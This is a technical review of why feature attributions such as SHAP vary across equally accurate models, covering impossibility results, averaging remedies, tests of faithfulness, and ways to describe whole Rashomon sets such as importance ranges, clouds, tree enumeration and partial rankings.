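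The theorem's only premise, which the preprint calls the Rashomon property, is that for any two features in a correlated group, the first has the larger attribution in one model and the second has the larger attribution in another. Suppose one credit model relies more on income and another relies more on debt. A complete ranking must place one feature above the other, and a stable ranking must keep the same order for both models. Either order is unfaithful to one of the models, so no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful.

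The premise, as the preprint defines it, does not require the two models to be accurate, so a class could satisfy it with one good model and one useless one. A separate symmetry argument shows that equally accurate models can rank features differently. Suppose that swapping income and debt would leave the joint distribution of features and outcomes unchanged. If a model relies more on income, swapping its income and debt inputs produces a model with the same expected loss, but in which debt has the larger attribution. If the training procedure also treats the two features alike, each ranking is equally likely, and two independently trained models disagree half the time.

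Conditional SHAP values have the same problem. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.9, the credits for the model $f=x_1$ were 0.55 for $x_1$ and 0.45 for $x_2$. For the model $f=x_2$ the credits are swapped, so the features' ranking still reverses.

Real features are rarely exactly interchangeable. Let $\Delta$ be the average gap between two features' importances over many retrained models, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of that gap from model to model. If the gaps are normally distributed, the share of models that reverse the average order is

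$$
\Phi(-\Delta/\sigma)
$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The share is 50% when $\Delta$ is zero, 16% when $\Delta$ equals $\sigma$ and 2% when it is twice $\sigma$. The preprint compares this formula with 1,325 correlated pairs from six datasets. It fits well when $\Delta$ is at least half of $\sigma$. For the 674 pairs with smaller gaps, it predicts an average of 40%, but the measured average was only 18%. Even among nearly tied features, a coin flip was therefore not the typical result.

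### Does the first split decide which feature leads?

Gradient boosting builds trees one after another and fits each to the errors left by the earlier ones. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* that this favors whichever of two correlated features the first tree splits on. In their account, chance largely decides which feature that is, and the split removes much of the signal the two share. This leaves less for the other feature to explain, so the first keeps a slight advantage that builds up over later trees.

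*The Attribution Impossibility* gives a formula for the size of the lead. In a model with $T$ trees and two features with correlation $\rho$, it assigns $T/(2-\rho^2)$ splits to the first feature and $(1-\rho^2)T/(2-\rho^2)$ to the other. If importance is proportional to the number of splits, then

$$
\frac{\text{importance of the first feature}}{\text{importance of the other}}=\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}
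$$

With 100 trees and a correlation of 0.9, the features get 84 and 16 splits, a ratio of about 5.3. The derivation assumes that the first split captures the main signal, that each tree makes only a small correction, and that every split adds the same amount of importance. The last assumption is only approximate. On breast cancer data, the standard deviation of importance per split across models was 35% of the mean for trees with one split and 66% for trees six levels deep.

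The three researchers also correct the formula, because a single split can only separate high values from low ones. For a normally distributed feature, such a split captures $2/\pi$ of the variance, or about 64%. The corrected ratio is $1/(1-\alpha\rho^2)$, and $\alpha = 0.60$ best fits their simulations with one-split trees. At a correlation of 0.9, this reduces the predicted ratio from 5.3 to 1.9. The measured ratios of split counts for groups of five features were as follows.

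| Depth of trees | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 1.99 |
| 3 | 1.19 | 1.30 |
| 6 | 1.65 | 1.90 |
| 10 | 2.23 | 2.49 |
| Uncorrected formula | 1.10 | 5.26 |

Correlation has much less effect than the original formula predicts. With the deepest trees, most of the imbalance is already there at a correlation of 0.3.

The explanation of why the first feature stays ahead also fails in a simple example. Suppose the outcome is $x_1+x_2$, the features are standardized with a correlation of 0.9, and each boosting step adds one tenth of the best fit on a single feature. At the start, both features have a covariance of 1.9 with the outcome. If the first step uses $x_1$, the covariance with the remaining error falls to 1.71 for $x_1$ and 1.73 for $x_2$. The second step therefore uses $x_2$, and later steps keep the two features close to balance. The second step also switches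 to $x_2$ if the learners are one-split trees. A lasting lead must come from something else, such as chance differences between the features in the sample.

Caraker and colleagues tested their account with five equally important features at a correlation of 0.9. As they added trees to a single boosted model, the leading feature's share of the group's importance kept growing. The share stayed flat when they divided the same total number of trees among independently trained models and averaged the SHAP values. Averaging independent models therefore prevents the concentration, but the test doesn't establish that the first split causes it. A boosted model with more trees also fits chance differences in its sample more closely, much as a regression does when its penalty is weak, and this could explain the growth instead.

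In a random forest, each tree trains independently on its own resample of the data. Two interchangeable features therefore get about the same number of splits over many trees, and the preprint's ratio approaches 1. This makes one forest's explanation less lopsided, but the ranking can still flip between forests, for example if the importances are 0.51 and 0.49 in one forest and 0.49 and 0.51 in the next.

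Correlation alone does not force the Lasso to drop a feature, so the preprint's claim that the Lasso has an infinite ratio at any positive correlation is too strong. The preprint bases this claim on the Lasso keeping one feature from each correlated group and dropping the rest. Suppose again that the outcome is $x_1+x_2$ with a correlation of 0.9, and the Lasso minimizes half the average squared error plus 0.1 times the sum of the absolute weights. With unlimited data, both weights are 0.95, though the Lasso may well drop one of the features in a small, noisy sample. The preprint includes no experiments on the Lasso or on random forests.

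The three researchers checked their theory with Lean, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical proof. The preprint lists 305 theorems and 16 axioms, and the checking exposed two contradictions in an earlier version. But Lean cannot check whether the axioms describe real boosting. The split counts are among the axioms, so the verified ratio is one assumed count divided by another. The impossibility theorem needs only its premise, not these axioms, but Lean cannot establish that premise for a bank's data either.

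### How often do rankings flip in practice?

The preprint's most detailed example uses 50 models trained with XGBoost, a boosting program, on measurements of 569 breast tumours. Worst perimeter and worst area have a correlation of 0.98, and their importance order flipped at a rate of 48%. Mean area and mean concave points have a correlation of 0.82 but very different importances, and their order flipped at a rate of 2%. On loan records from LendingClub, none of the three correlated pairs was unstable. For their order to be unstable, correlated features must therefore also be about equally important.

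It is unclear how close to equal the features' true effects must be, because two tables in *The Attribution Impossibility* give conflicting results. Both report simulations of two features with a correlation of 0.9. When the true effects differ by 0.2, for example 1.1 and 0.9, the flip rate is 48% in one table and zero in the other.

Some of the flips on the tumour data came from the test cases rather than the models. Each model had its own training and test split, so the researchers computed its SHAP values on a different set of patients. With these separate splits, 162 of the 435 feature pairs flipped more than 10% of the time, compared with 102 when all the models shared the same split. The remaining variation came from the random samples of rows that XGBoost used for its trees. With all random sampling switched off, every run gave the same ranking, though new data or new settings could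 still change it.

Neural networks were less stable. Across 20 retrained networks, 380 of the 435 feature pairs flipped more than 10% of the time. As a control, the researchers kept one network and recomputed its SHAP values 20 times with new background samples. Only 47 pairs flipped that often, so most of the instability came from retraining.

To estimate how common the problem is, they trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets and examined every pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 in absolute value. They counted a dataset as unstable if, for at least one such pair, more than 10% of the models put the two features in the less common order. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable, with a 95% confidence interval of 56% to 77%. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for those with 20 or more.

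A dataset with hundreds of feature pairs can easily have at least one unstable pair, which helps explain why the share rises with the number of features. The unstable pair may also consist of two features that hardly matter, so a user who reads only the top three features might never notice the flip.

The preprint calls 68% a conservative lower bound because the survey had little statistical power. It gives the power as 32% in some places and about 60% in others. Its table shows that these figures apply to different cases. With 20 models, the chance of flagging a pair is 32% if the less common order has a true probability of 10%, and 60% if that probability is 15%.

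Even given these two figures, the true share could be lower than 68% as well as higher, because the survey can also flag stable pairs by mistake. A pair whose less common order has a true probability of 5% should not count as unstable, but the survey flags it 7.5% of the time. If a dataset had 20 such pairs and they were independent, the survey would flag at least one of them 79% of the time. Real pairs are not independent, so this is only an illustration.

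### Averaging explanations over retrained models

The proposed remedy is DASH, short for Diversified Aggregation of SHAP. In its simplest form, an analyst retrains the model about 25 times with different random seeds, computes each feature's average absolute SHAP value in each model, and averages those values across the models. For each pair of features, the analyst divides the average difference by its standard error and reports a tie if the result is below 1.96. This keeps the ranking stable but gives up completeness, since tied features are left unordered.

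Averaging does reduce the flips. In one simulation in *The Attribution Impossibility*, the flip rate for correlated features fell from 16–19% with single models to 3–4% with averages of 25. For the two tumour features with a correlation of 0.98, averages of 25 models still flipped at a rate of 30%. The rate was zero for averages of 50, but there were only 50 models to draw from, so every average used the same ones. To bring the rate down to 5%, the preprint's own formula requires

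$$
M\ge 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}
$$

models. For this pair, $\Delta$ is about 0.15 times $\sigma$, so the analyst would need about 120.

Whether two features tie also depends on how many models the analyst trains. With the same gap of 0.15 standard deviations, the expected test result is 0.75 for 25 models, which is a tie, and 2.1 for 200 models, which is not. A tie means that the analyst has not yet detected a difference, and the features may still differ in importance.

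Caraker and colleagues also built a longer version of DASH. It trains 200 boosted models with random settings and lets each tree use only 10–50% of the features, so that different models rely on different members of a correlated group. It discards the less accurate models, selects up to 30 of the rest that use the features differently, and averages their SHAP values for each case.

They scored how consistent the rankings were over repeated runs. On the tumour data, the longer version scored 0.925, plain retraining with new seeds 0.862 and the usual single best model 0.376. On synthetic data with a correlation of 0.9, the longer version and plain retraining both scored about 0.98, against 0.958 for the single best model. Most of the benefit therefore comes from averaging independent models. Their "accuracy" score for the synthetic explanations measures agreement with an equal division of credit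 within each correlated group, which they acknowledge is a target they chose.

A stable average may not explain the model a bank uses. Suppose half of the retrained models are $2x_1$ and the other half are $2x_2$. DASH gives the two features equal importance, but if the bank uses $2x_1$, its model doesn't use $x_2$ at all. The preprint acknowledges that explaining one model and explaining what a class of models tends to learn are different goals. For a deployed model, it recommends reporting that model's own SHAP values, with a warning about instability, alongside the average. Bensmail's averaged gene lists had the same weakness, since most of them combined genes more fully than any of the underlying models did.

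Averaging the signed SHAP values of several models exactly explains the model that averages their predictions, because the SHAP values of a sum of models are the sums of their SHAP values. For example, the average of $2x_1$ and $2x_2$ is $x_1+x_2$, which uses both features. A bank that used this combined model to decide applications could give its customers a stable explanation of that model.

The longer version of DASH averages signed values, while the simple version averages absolute values. If debt raises the predicted risk in one model and lowers it equally in another, averaging absolute values makes debt look important, even though it has no effect on the combined model's prediction.

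Paillard and others argue for explaining one large ensemble instead of averaging the explanations of several models. Caraker and colleagues disagree, partly because a single boosted model with about 15,000 trees gave the least consistent rankings of any method they tried. But that model was one long sequence of trees. An ensemble can also combine independently trained models, and its explanation is then the average of their explanations, which is what Caraker and colleagues recommend.

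### One model can be enough for an explanation to mislead

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a different result, on what a user can learn from an attribution about how one fixed model behaves near one case. For example, a refused applicant may want to know whether a slightly higher income would raise the score. The result doesn't require correlated features or a second good model.

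Their result covers attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of its features, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties, so *The Attribution Impossibility* is wrong to describe the result as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist.

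Two models that use only income show the difficulty. Suppose the baseline income is 0 and the applicant's is 1. The first model's score rises steadily from 0 to 1 over that range. The second model's score rises from 0 to 2 at an income of 0.5, then falls to 1 at an income of 1. Income's attribution must be 1 in both models, because the applicant's score is 1 higher than the baseline score. But a slightly higher income would raise the applicant's score in the first model and lower it in the second.

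These two models have the same attribution, so any rule that uses it to guess whether the score is rising must treat them the same way. If the rule has an 80% chance of being right about the first model, it has only a 20% chance of being right about the second. Averaged over the two models, it does no better than a coin flip. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs exist whenever the class of models is flexible enough and the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood of interest. Neural networks are usually flexible enough, but linear models are not.

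The theorem is about the worst case, so it does not show that SHAP usually misleads. Bilodeau and colleagues also tested attribution methods on eight standard datasets and found that complete and linear methods could fail on average too. As an example of the risk, they quote a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival. A criterion can have a value near zero and still affect survival, because effects in opposite directions can cancel.

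Averaging over retrained models does not solve this problem. The average of their signed SHAP values is the SHAP explanation of the averaged model, and the theorem applies to that model too. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what the user wants to know and then querying the model repeatedly. To find out whether a higher income would help, the analyst can raise the income in the application and look at the new score. For very small changes, the gradient gives the answer. But when features depend on each other, the analyst still has to choose changes that could occur in reality.

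### Can tests tell which explanations are faithful?

When explanations of good models differ, the models may work differently, or the explanation method may be at fault. One way to check is to score each explanation against a known correct answer. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues argue in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) that this can reward the same explanation for models that work differently. In image recognition, for example, testers often consider an explanation good if it highlights the object in the picture. If a model recognizes boats by the water around them, a faithful explanation would then score badly, and a false one that highlights the boat would score well.

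Another example uses two linear models that make similar predictions, one with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and the other with weights of 0.5 and 0.3. Common scores compare only the order and signs of the features, so the same explanation scores best for both models. This example is weaker because both models rank the features in the same order. It shows that the scores are coarse, but they would still detect a model that reversed the order.

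Rawal and colleagues propose that a score for explanations should depend on the case and on the model, but not on how the model treats unrealistic inputs. Their test, AXE, finds real cases with similar values of the features that an explanation ranks as most important. It then predicts the model's decision from the model's decisions on those cases. The more often these predictions are correct, the higher the explanation scores.

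AXE was tested on deceptive models of the kind that Slack and others built. These models decided real cases by race or gender, but SHAP or LIME credited a harmless feature. In all ten comparisons on lending and criminal justice data, AXE scored the true explanation above the false ones. A test that changes the features named as important and measures how far the prediction moves failed in three of the comparisons, and a test that changes the features named as unimportant failed in seven.

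These were easy cases for AXE because a single feature determined the decisions on real data. AXE measures how well a feature predicts the model's output, and a feature the model ignores can still predict that output if it is correlated with one the model uses. Suppose a model accepts everyone with a positive $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, and the two features are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.99. The sign of $x_2$ matches the decision in about 95% of cases, so an explanation that names $x_2$ scores almost as well as one that names $x_1$. If $x_2$ were an exact copy of $x_1$, the two explanations would get the same score.

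In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) check whether explanations and predictions fit together, which doesn't require knowing the correct answer. This approach comes from software testing, where engineers often know how two outputs should relate even when they don't know what either should be. They trained 85 models on each of two datasets, Californian house prices and wine quality, and kept the models whose squared error was within 15% of the best. This left 16 models for houses and 27 for wine. They then shifted one feature at a time for 50 test cases and counted how often each expected relation failed.

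| Expected relation | Houses: SHAP | Houses: LIME | Wine: SHAP | Wine: LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The top feature moves the prediction more than the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| Models with the same top feature respond to it in the same direction | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| Models with different top features are each more sensitive to their own | 76% | 72% | 66% | Almost never applies |
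| Features with attributions near zero have little effect | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| The top two features' effects are in proportion to their attributions | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

The third relation tests whether different explanations reflect different models. It requires each of two models to be more sensitive to its own top feature than the other model is. If these two comparisons were independent coin flips, the relation would fail 75% of the time, so the results are close to chance. Spieker and colleagues conclude that differences between explanations often come from the explanation method rather than the models.

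The test does not fully support that conclusion because it measures something different from SHAP, just as the gradient differs from gradient times input. Suppose the model is $x_1+2x_2$ and both features average zero. A case with $x_1=3$ and $x_2=1$ has SHAP values of 3 and 2, but adding 1 to each feature in turn raises the prediction by 1 and 2. The first relation therefore fails even though the SHAP values are correct. Some failures of the third relation may have the same cause.

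Two models had different top features in only 10–12% of comparisons under SHAP and 3% or fewer under LIME. The models may have learned much the same thing, since all the house price models used boosting and the wine models were boosted or averaged trees. LIME may also hide real differences by fitting a simple formula to every model. Spieker and colleagues leave this question open and warn that agreement under LIME does not prove that the models agree.

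## How can a whole set of good models be described?

If good models have different explanations and no test can single one out, an analyst can report how much the explanations vary across the Rashomon set. The simplest way is to give each feature a range of importance values instead of a single value.

### Model class reliance

Fisher and colleagues introduced model class reliance, the range from a feature's lowest to its highest permutation importance across the Rashomon set. They use the ratio form of permutation importance, written $MR(f)$ for a model $f$, so a value of 1 means no reliance. If both ends of the range are close to 1, no good model relies much on the feature, and the analyst can drop it with little loss of accuracy. If both ends are well above 1, every good model relies on it. If the range starts at 1 and extends far above it, some good models ignore the feature and others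 depend on it, so its importance in one model is weak evidence of its importance in the others.

The range can be very wide in the two-feature example. For a model with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, shuffling $x_1$ raises the expected squared error by $2w_1(1+\rho-\rho w_2)$. At a correlation of 0.99, the models $x_1+x_2$, $2x_1$ and $2x_2$ differ in loss by at most 0.02, but shuffling $x_1$ raises their losses by 2, 7.96 and 0. A tolerance of 0.05 allows models that are even further apart. The table gives the ranges over all models within that tolerance, counting slightly negative increases as zero.

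| Correlation | Weight of $x_1$ | Rise in loss after shuffling $x_1$ | Rise after shuffling $x_1$ only among cases with the same $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 to 1.22 | 1.55 to 2.45 | 1.55 to 2.45 |
| 0.99 | −0.59 to 2.59 | 0 to 13.2 | 0 to 0.10 |

When the features are uncorrelated, every good model relies on $x_1$ to a similar degree. At a correlation of 0.99, a good model may ignore $x_1$, rely on it heavily or even give it a negative weight. Permutation importance does not show that the weight is negative. In the model with weights of −0.59 and 2.57, shuffling $x_1$ raises the loss by 0.65, much as it might in a model with a small positive weight. An analyst should therefore also report whether a feature's effect has the same direction in every good model.

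The last column uses conditional shuffling, which Fisher and colleagues also propose for correlated features. At a correlation of 0.99, the conditional range for $x_1$ is narrow and close to zero, so no good model gains much from information that only $x_1$ contains. Together, the two ranges show that a model may use $x_1$ heavily even though $x_2$ could supply nearly all the same information.

If the other features take only a few values, the analyst can estimate the conditional version by swapping values of $x_1$ between cases that match on those features. Otherwise, Fisher and colleagues suggest predicting $x_1$ from the other features and swapping only the prediction errors. This assumes that the errors do not depend on those features.

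### Searching for the ends of the range

Most model classes contain too many models to check one by one, so Fisher and colleagues use optimization to put limits on the range. For the lower end, they choose a number $\gamma$ and find the smallest value, $h$, that any model in the class gives for $\gamma$ times its original loss plus its shuffled loss. Every model's shuffled loss is then at least $h$ minus $\gamma$ times its original loss. If $h$ is not negative and a good model's original loss is at most $c$, dividing by the original loss gives

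$$
MR(f)\ \ge\ \frac{h}{c}-\gamma
$$

Any such $\gamma$ gives a valid limit, and a binary search finds the $\gamma$ that gives the tightest one. In the uncorrelated example, $c$ is 1.05. With $\gamma=1$, the limit is 2.33, which proves that no good model has a reliance below that value. Setting $\gamma=3.47$ raises the limit to 2.48, and one of the good models has exactly that reliance.

The search for the upper end favors models with a low original loss and a high shuffled loss. It is often harder than the search for the lower end because the quantity to minimize can have several local minima. Both ends are tractable for linear models and some more flexible classes, but Fisher and colleagues left neural networks as an open problem.

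They applied the method to COMPAS, using records of 3,373 defendants from Broward County, Florida. The outcome was each defendant's COMPAS score for violent reoffending, not whether the defendant reoffended. They predicted it with kernel models, which compare each case with a set of reference cases, and set the tolerance at 10% of the cross-validated loss.

| Features shuffled together | Reliance of the reference model | Range over good models | 95% bootstrap interval for the range |
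|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.00 to 1.73 |
| Age, number of prior offences, felony charge | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

Shuffling race and sex could raise a good model's loss by as much as 56%, although they hardly seem to matter in the reference model. Their range does not overlap with the range for age, prior offences and the charge, so every good model relied more on those three variables than on race and sex. This finding is less certain than it looks, because the bootstrap intervals, which allow for sampling error, do overlap slightly.

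Applying these ranges to COMPAS itself also requires assuming that the class contains a good model that relies on each group of features as much as COMPAS relies on that group or on unrecorded proxies for it. Nobody outside the company can check this. Low reliance on recorded race also does not show that the score is free of racial bias. Fisher and colleagues note that prior convictions can act as a proxy for race because arrest rates differ between racial groups, and they counted prior offences among the acceptable features.

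### Variable importance clouds

Separate ranges do not show how the importance of one feature depends on that of another. At a correlation of 0.99, both features in the example have a range from 0 to 13.2. A good model can ignore either feature but not both, because the increases in loss from shuffling each one always add up to about 4 or more.

Dong and Rudin (2019), in *Variable Importance Clouds*, represent each good model as a point with one coordinate for the importance of each feature. Together, the points form the cloud. A cloud in 20 dimensions can't be viewed directly, so they plot two features at a time.

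A downward slope in these plots suggests that one feature can replace the other. The models $2x_1$, $x_1+x_2$ and $2x_2$ lie at (7.96, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 7.96), so $x_1$ is most important when $x_2$ is not needed. An upward slope means that the features tend to be important together, as would happen if the outcome were $x_1-x_2$ plus noise. At a correlation of 0.99, $x_1-x_2$ varies so little that ignoring both features raises the loss by only 0.02. The two features could have equally wide importance ranges in both cases, but dropping both features would be harmless only in the second.

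A small cloud means that all good models have nearly the same pattern of importance. In the uncorrelated example with a tolerance of 0.05, the cloud is a disc centred on (2, 2) with a radius of 0.45. The cloud's shape does not depend on the features' units, such as whether the analyst records income in pounds or in thousands of pounds.

Dong and Rudin approximate the cloud with an ellipsoid, but strong correlation makes the cloud curved. They warn that the approximation is less accurate for large Rashomon sets and strongly correlated features. At a correlation of 0.99, it would give $x_1$ a range from −4.3 to 8.3 instead of 0 to 13.2. Because a cloud is most useful when the features are strongly correlated, the analyst should compute it directly in those cases rather than rely on the ellipsoid.

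Ning, Ong and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley variable importance clouds for interpretable machine learning*, build clouds from SHAP values and pool the results across good models. They illustrate the method with criminal justice and medical records. Like averaged SHAP values, a pooled average may not describe any of the good models, so the spread of the cloud matters as much as its centre.

### Listing every good decision tree

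For small decision trees, an analyst can find the whole Rashomon set instead of only its extremes. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) does this with the TreeFARMS algorithm, which works with yes-or-no features. It scores each tree by its error rate plus a penalty for each leaf, or final branch. With a penalty of 0.005, an extra leaf improves the score only if it reduces the error rate by more than half a percentage point.

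Ten yes-or-no features allow more than a billion billion trees with up to four levels of questions, so TreeFARMS has to rule out most of them without building them. To do this, it calculates the best (lowest) score an unfinished tree could reach. Suppose the best tree scores 0.20, the tolerance is 10% and the penalty is 0.01 per leaf. A good tree must score at most 0.22. If an unfinished tree has six leaves and its completed leaves already misclassify 17% of all cases, it will score at least 0.23 even if the rest of it makes no mistakes. TreeFARMS can discard it and every tree that would grow from it. Cases with identical features but different outcomes allow it to discard even more, because any tree must get some of those cases wrong.

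TreeFARMS saves memory by storing each shared part only once. If 1,000 good left branches and 1,000 good right branches fit under the same opening question, they can form up to a million trees, but the algorithm stores only 2,000 branches.

On COMPAS data, a penalty of 0.005 and a tolerance of 15% gave about $10^{12}$ trees, too many to fit in memory, but Xin and colleagues could still draw random samples from the stored structure. Parikh reports that more than 1,000 COMPAS trees come within 1% of the best. The two counts may use different penalties, but even with the smaller count, explaining only the best tree would be arbitrary.

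To find out how much the trees' explanations differ, the analyst computes a feature's importance in each tree and takes the lowest and highest values. If the algorithm has listed the full set, a narrow range means that all good trees of this kind rely on the feature to a similar degree on this dataset. If the range is wide, the analyst can inspect the trees at its two ends to see which features each one uses.

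This certainty applies only to the chosen class. The features must be yes-or-no questions, so the analyst has to turn income into questions such as "Is income below 30 thousand?" A different cutoff could admit other good trees. Xin and colleagues also tested random forests and a Bayesian method that generates many trees, and found that neither sampled the Rashomon set effectively.

### New samples and missing variables

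Even an exact list of good models could change with a different sample of people. Fisher and colleagues prove limits that allow for this by enlarging the tolerance. If two models' losses on any one case differ by at most 1, the formula adds about 0.05 to the tolerance for 2,873 cases and 95% confidence. They also correct for error in the estimated importance. They consider the resulting intervals too wide to be practical, so they used the bootstrap for COMPAS.

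The Rashomon importance distribution, which Donnelly and others introduced in 2023, uses resampling from the start. The analyst draws many resamples of the data, finds the Rashomon set for each, and computes a feature's importance in every good model. For each level of importance, the analyst then finds the share of good models in which the feature exceeds that level and averages this share over the resamples. If income's importance exceeds a given level in 90%, 70% and 80% of the good models in three resamples, the average is 80%. According to Parikh, the importance estimates are stable because they cover variation between samples as well as between models.

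If nearly all of the distribution lies well above the value for no reliance, most good models probably rely on the feature and would also do so in a new sample. A wide distribution could mean that reliance varies among good models within each resample or that it varies between resamples. The analyst can tell which by comparing the resamples. More data may narrow the distribution in the second case but often will not in the first.

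A distribution also shows how common an extreme result is. In the two-feature example, a tolerance of 0.05 and a correlation of 0.99 allow $x_1$ to have a negative weight, but only about 13% of the good pairs of weights include a negative $x_1$ weight if every pair counts equally. Counting models equally is a convention, and among trees it gives a feature more influence if many near-copies of the same tree use it, even though those copies add no evidence.

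Resampling cannot reveal the effect of an unrecorded variable. Suppose the outcome is $x_1+u$ plus noise with a variance of 1, where $u$ is unrecorded, and $x_1$ and $u$ are standardized with a correlation of 0.5. The best model using only $x_1$ is $1.5x_1$, because the weight of $x_1$ also includes part of the effect of $u$. With a tolerance of 0.05, that weight ranges from 1.28 to 1.72, however many cases the analyst collects. The range is narrow but excludes the true weight of 1.

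Donnelly and others extended their approach to unobserved variables in 2025. Parikh describes their bounds on variable importance as the first to account for competing models, limited data and omitted variables together. Any such bound depends on an assumption about how much the missing variables could matter, which cannot be estimated from the recorded data. A reader who wants to understand only the model, not the world, does not need this extension, since a model with the term $1.5x_1$ gives $x_1$ a weight of 1.5 whatever variables are missing.

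### Keeping only what all good models agree on

An applicant who was refused credit may have little use for a cloud or a distribution. Partial rankings, which Laberge and others proposed, instead give a short list of statements that are true of every good model. Suppose three good credit models give one applicant's features the following attributions, where a positive number means that the feature raises the predicted risk.

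| Model | Debt | Income | Late payments | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.50 | −0.30 | +0.25 | +0.02 |
| B | +0.45 | −0.20 | +0.30 | −0.01 |
| C | +0.60 | −0.28 | +0.20 | +0.03 |

In all three models, debt has the largest effect and raises the risk. Income lowers the risk, late payments raise it, and both matter more than age. The partial ranking includes these statements. It does not order income and late payments, because model B ranks them differently from A and C, and it gives no direction for age.

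A partial ranking avoids the impossibility result for complete rankings by leaving some pairs of features unordered. If the lender's own model belongs to the set, every statement in the ranking is true of that model, whereas a statement about averaged SHAP values may not be. A ranking with many statements means that the good models largely agree. If few statements remain, either the models disagree widely or a few unusual models are exceptions to statements that hold for most of the others. Raising the tolerance can remove statements but never add any.

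A statement about a group of features may hold for every good model even when statements about the single features do not. In the two-feature example with a correlation of 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.05, a case might have a value of 1 for both features. The good models then differ in the sign of each feature's attribution and in which feature matters more. But the two attributions always sum to between 1.78 and 2.22, so in every good model the features together raise the prediction by about 2.

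### Sampling good neural networks

Nobody can list all the good versions of a neural network, because it may have millions of weights that vary continuously, so researchers sample them instead. They can retrain the network with new random seeds, which takes a full training run for each version. They can also train one network with dropout and keep dropout on afterwards. Each random choice of disabled neurons then gives a different model, and they keep the models that are accurate enough.

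A third method trains adapters, which are small additions to a network whose original weights stay fixed. *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses adapters to find good models that differ as much as possible. A concept bottleneck model classifies an image by first predicting concepts that people can name, such as stripes or paws, and then using only those predictions to choose a class. This makes it easy to see whether two models use different concepts to reach the same answer.

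Feng and colleagues trained ten models at once on top of one fixed network, each with its own adapters, concept predictors and final classifier. To keep all ten accurate, the training objective penalized the largest errors among them. It also rewarded differences between their predicted concepts. A model qualified as good if the sum of its classification and concept error rates on held-out data was within 0.03 of a reference model's. They describe this as roughly 1.5 percentage points on each, although a model could also be 3 points worse on one and match the reference on the other.

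Researchers measured variety by listing the ten most important concepts in each good model, ranked by SHAP, and counting the different concepts across the lists. Ten models could cover anywhere from 10 concepts, if all the lists were the same, to 100, if none overlapped.

| Method | Animals | Everyday objects | Birds | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapters | 59 | 61 | 63 | 57 |
| New random seeds | 43 | 36 | 51 | 36 |
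| Shared concepts, separate classifiers | 33 | 19 | No good models | No good models |
| Dropout | 19 | 14 | No good models | No good models |

A fifth dataset, with pictures of faces, had only six concepts to choose from, and every method that found good models covered all six. On the animal data, the adapters used 2.8 gibibytes of memory, while retraining used 37.1.

Feng and colleagues compared the concepts that models predicted for bobcats and leopards. On a scale where 1 means the same pattern, the average similarity was 0.99 for dropout variants, 0.85 for networks trained from new seeds and 0.16 for adapters. An analyst who relied on dropout would therefore have concluded that good models mostly use the same concepts. Dropout variants are so alike because they all come from the same trained weights, but networks trained from different seeds can also settle on similar concepts.

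The comparison favours adapters in some ways, because Feng and colleagues trained them to differ in their concepts, and because a method with fewer qualifying models has fewer lists to count. But it still shows that the other samples missed good models. The adapter sample cannot show how common each kind of explanation is, because Feng and colleagues trained the adapters to find unusual ones, so if three of the ten models rely on stripes, that does not mean 30% of good models do.

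All of these samples can understate the range. Fisher and colleagues point out that finding a good model proves only that the range extends at least that far. In the two-feature example with a correlation of 0.99, retraining a linear regression on 100 fresh samples of 10,000 cases each would give $x_1$ weights between about 0.8 and 1.2, but the true range at a tolerance of 0.05 is −0.59 to 2.59. Each retraining fits the best model to its sample, so it rarely produces models near the edge of the set.

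Drawing good models completely at random would not solve this either. If a linear model has 100 weights and its Rashomon set is an ellipsoid, 1,000 random draws would typically cover only about a third of any one weight's range, because most of the ellipsoid's volume is far from that weight's extremes. A wide range in a sample of good models is therefore strong evidence that good models disagree, but a narrow range may only mean that the search was too limited.

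### Defending the tolerance and the model class

The choice of tolerance can determine whether a feature looks essential. In the two-feature example with a correlation of 0.99, a tolerance of 0.01 allows weights on $x_1$ from 0.29 to 1.71, so every good model uses it. A tolerance of 0.03 widens the range to between −0.23 and 2.23, which includes zero, so some good models ignore $x_1$. An analyst who chose the tolerance after seeing these ranges could support either conclusion.

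The best defence is to set the tolerance in advance, based on the consequences of losing accuracy. For a lender that makes 10,000 decisions a year, a tolerance of one percentage point in the error rate allows up to 100 more mistakes a year. If the lender would not accept that in exchange for a better explanation, the tolerance is too high. Feng and colleagues also recommend fixing the criteria for choosing a model beforehand and reporting the other good models alongside it, to discourage people from picking whichever explanation suits them.

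Alternatively, the analyst can report the tolerance at which a conclusion stops being true. In the two-feature example, a good model can ignore $x_1$ once the tolerance reaches $1-\rho^2$, which is about 0.02 at a correlation of 0.99 and 1.0 when the features are uncorrelated. Readers can then judge whether a model with that much extra loss is still good. The search by Fisher and colleagues makes this tolerance fairly easy to report, because each step gives a limit that holds for every tolerance, although it is tightest near the one the analyst chose.

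Analysts also need to justify their choice of loss. For decision trees, Xin and colleagues use the set of accurate trees to find those that do well on other measures, such as balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight. An analyst can therefore check whether a feature's range depends on the measure without building a new set of trees from scratch.

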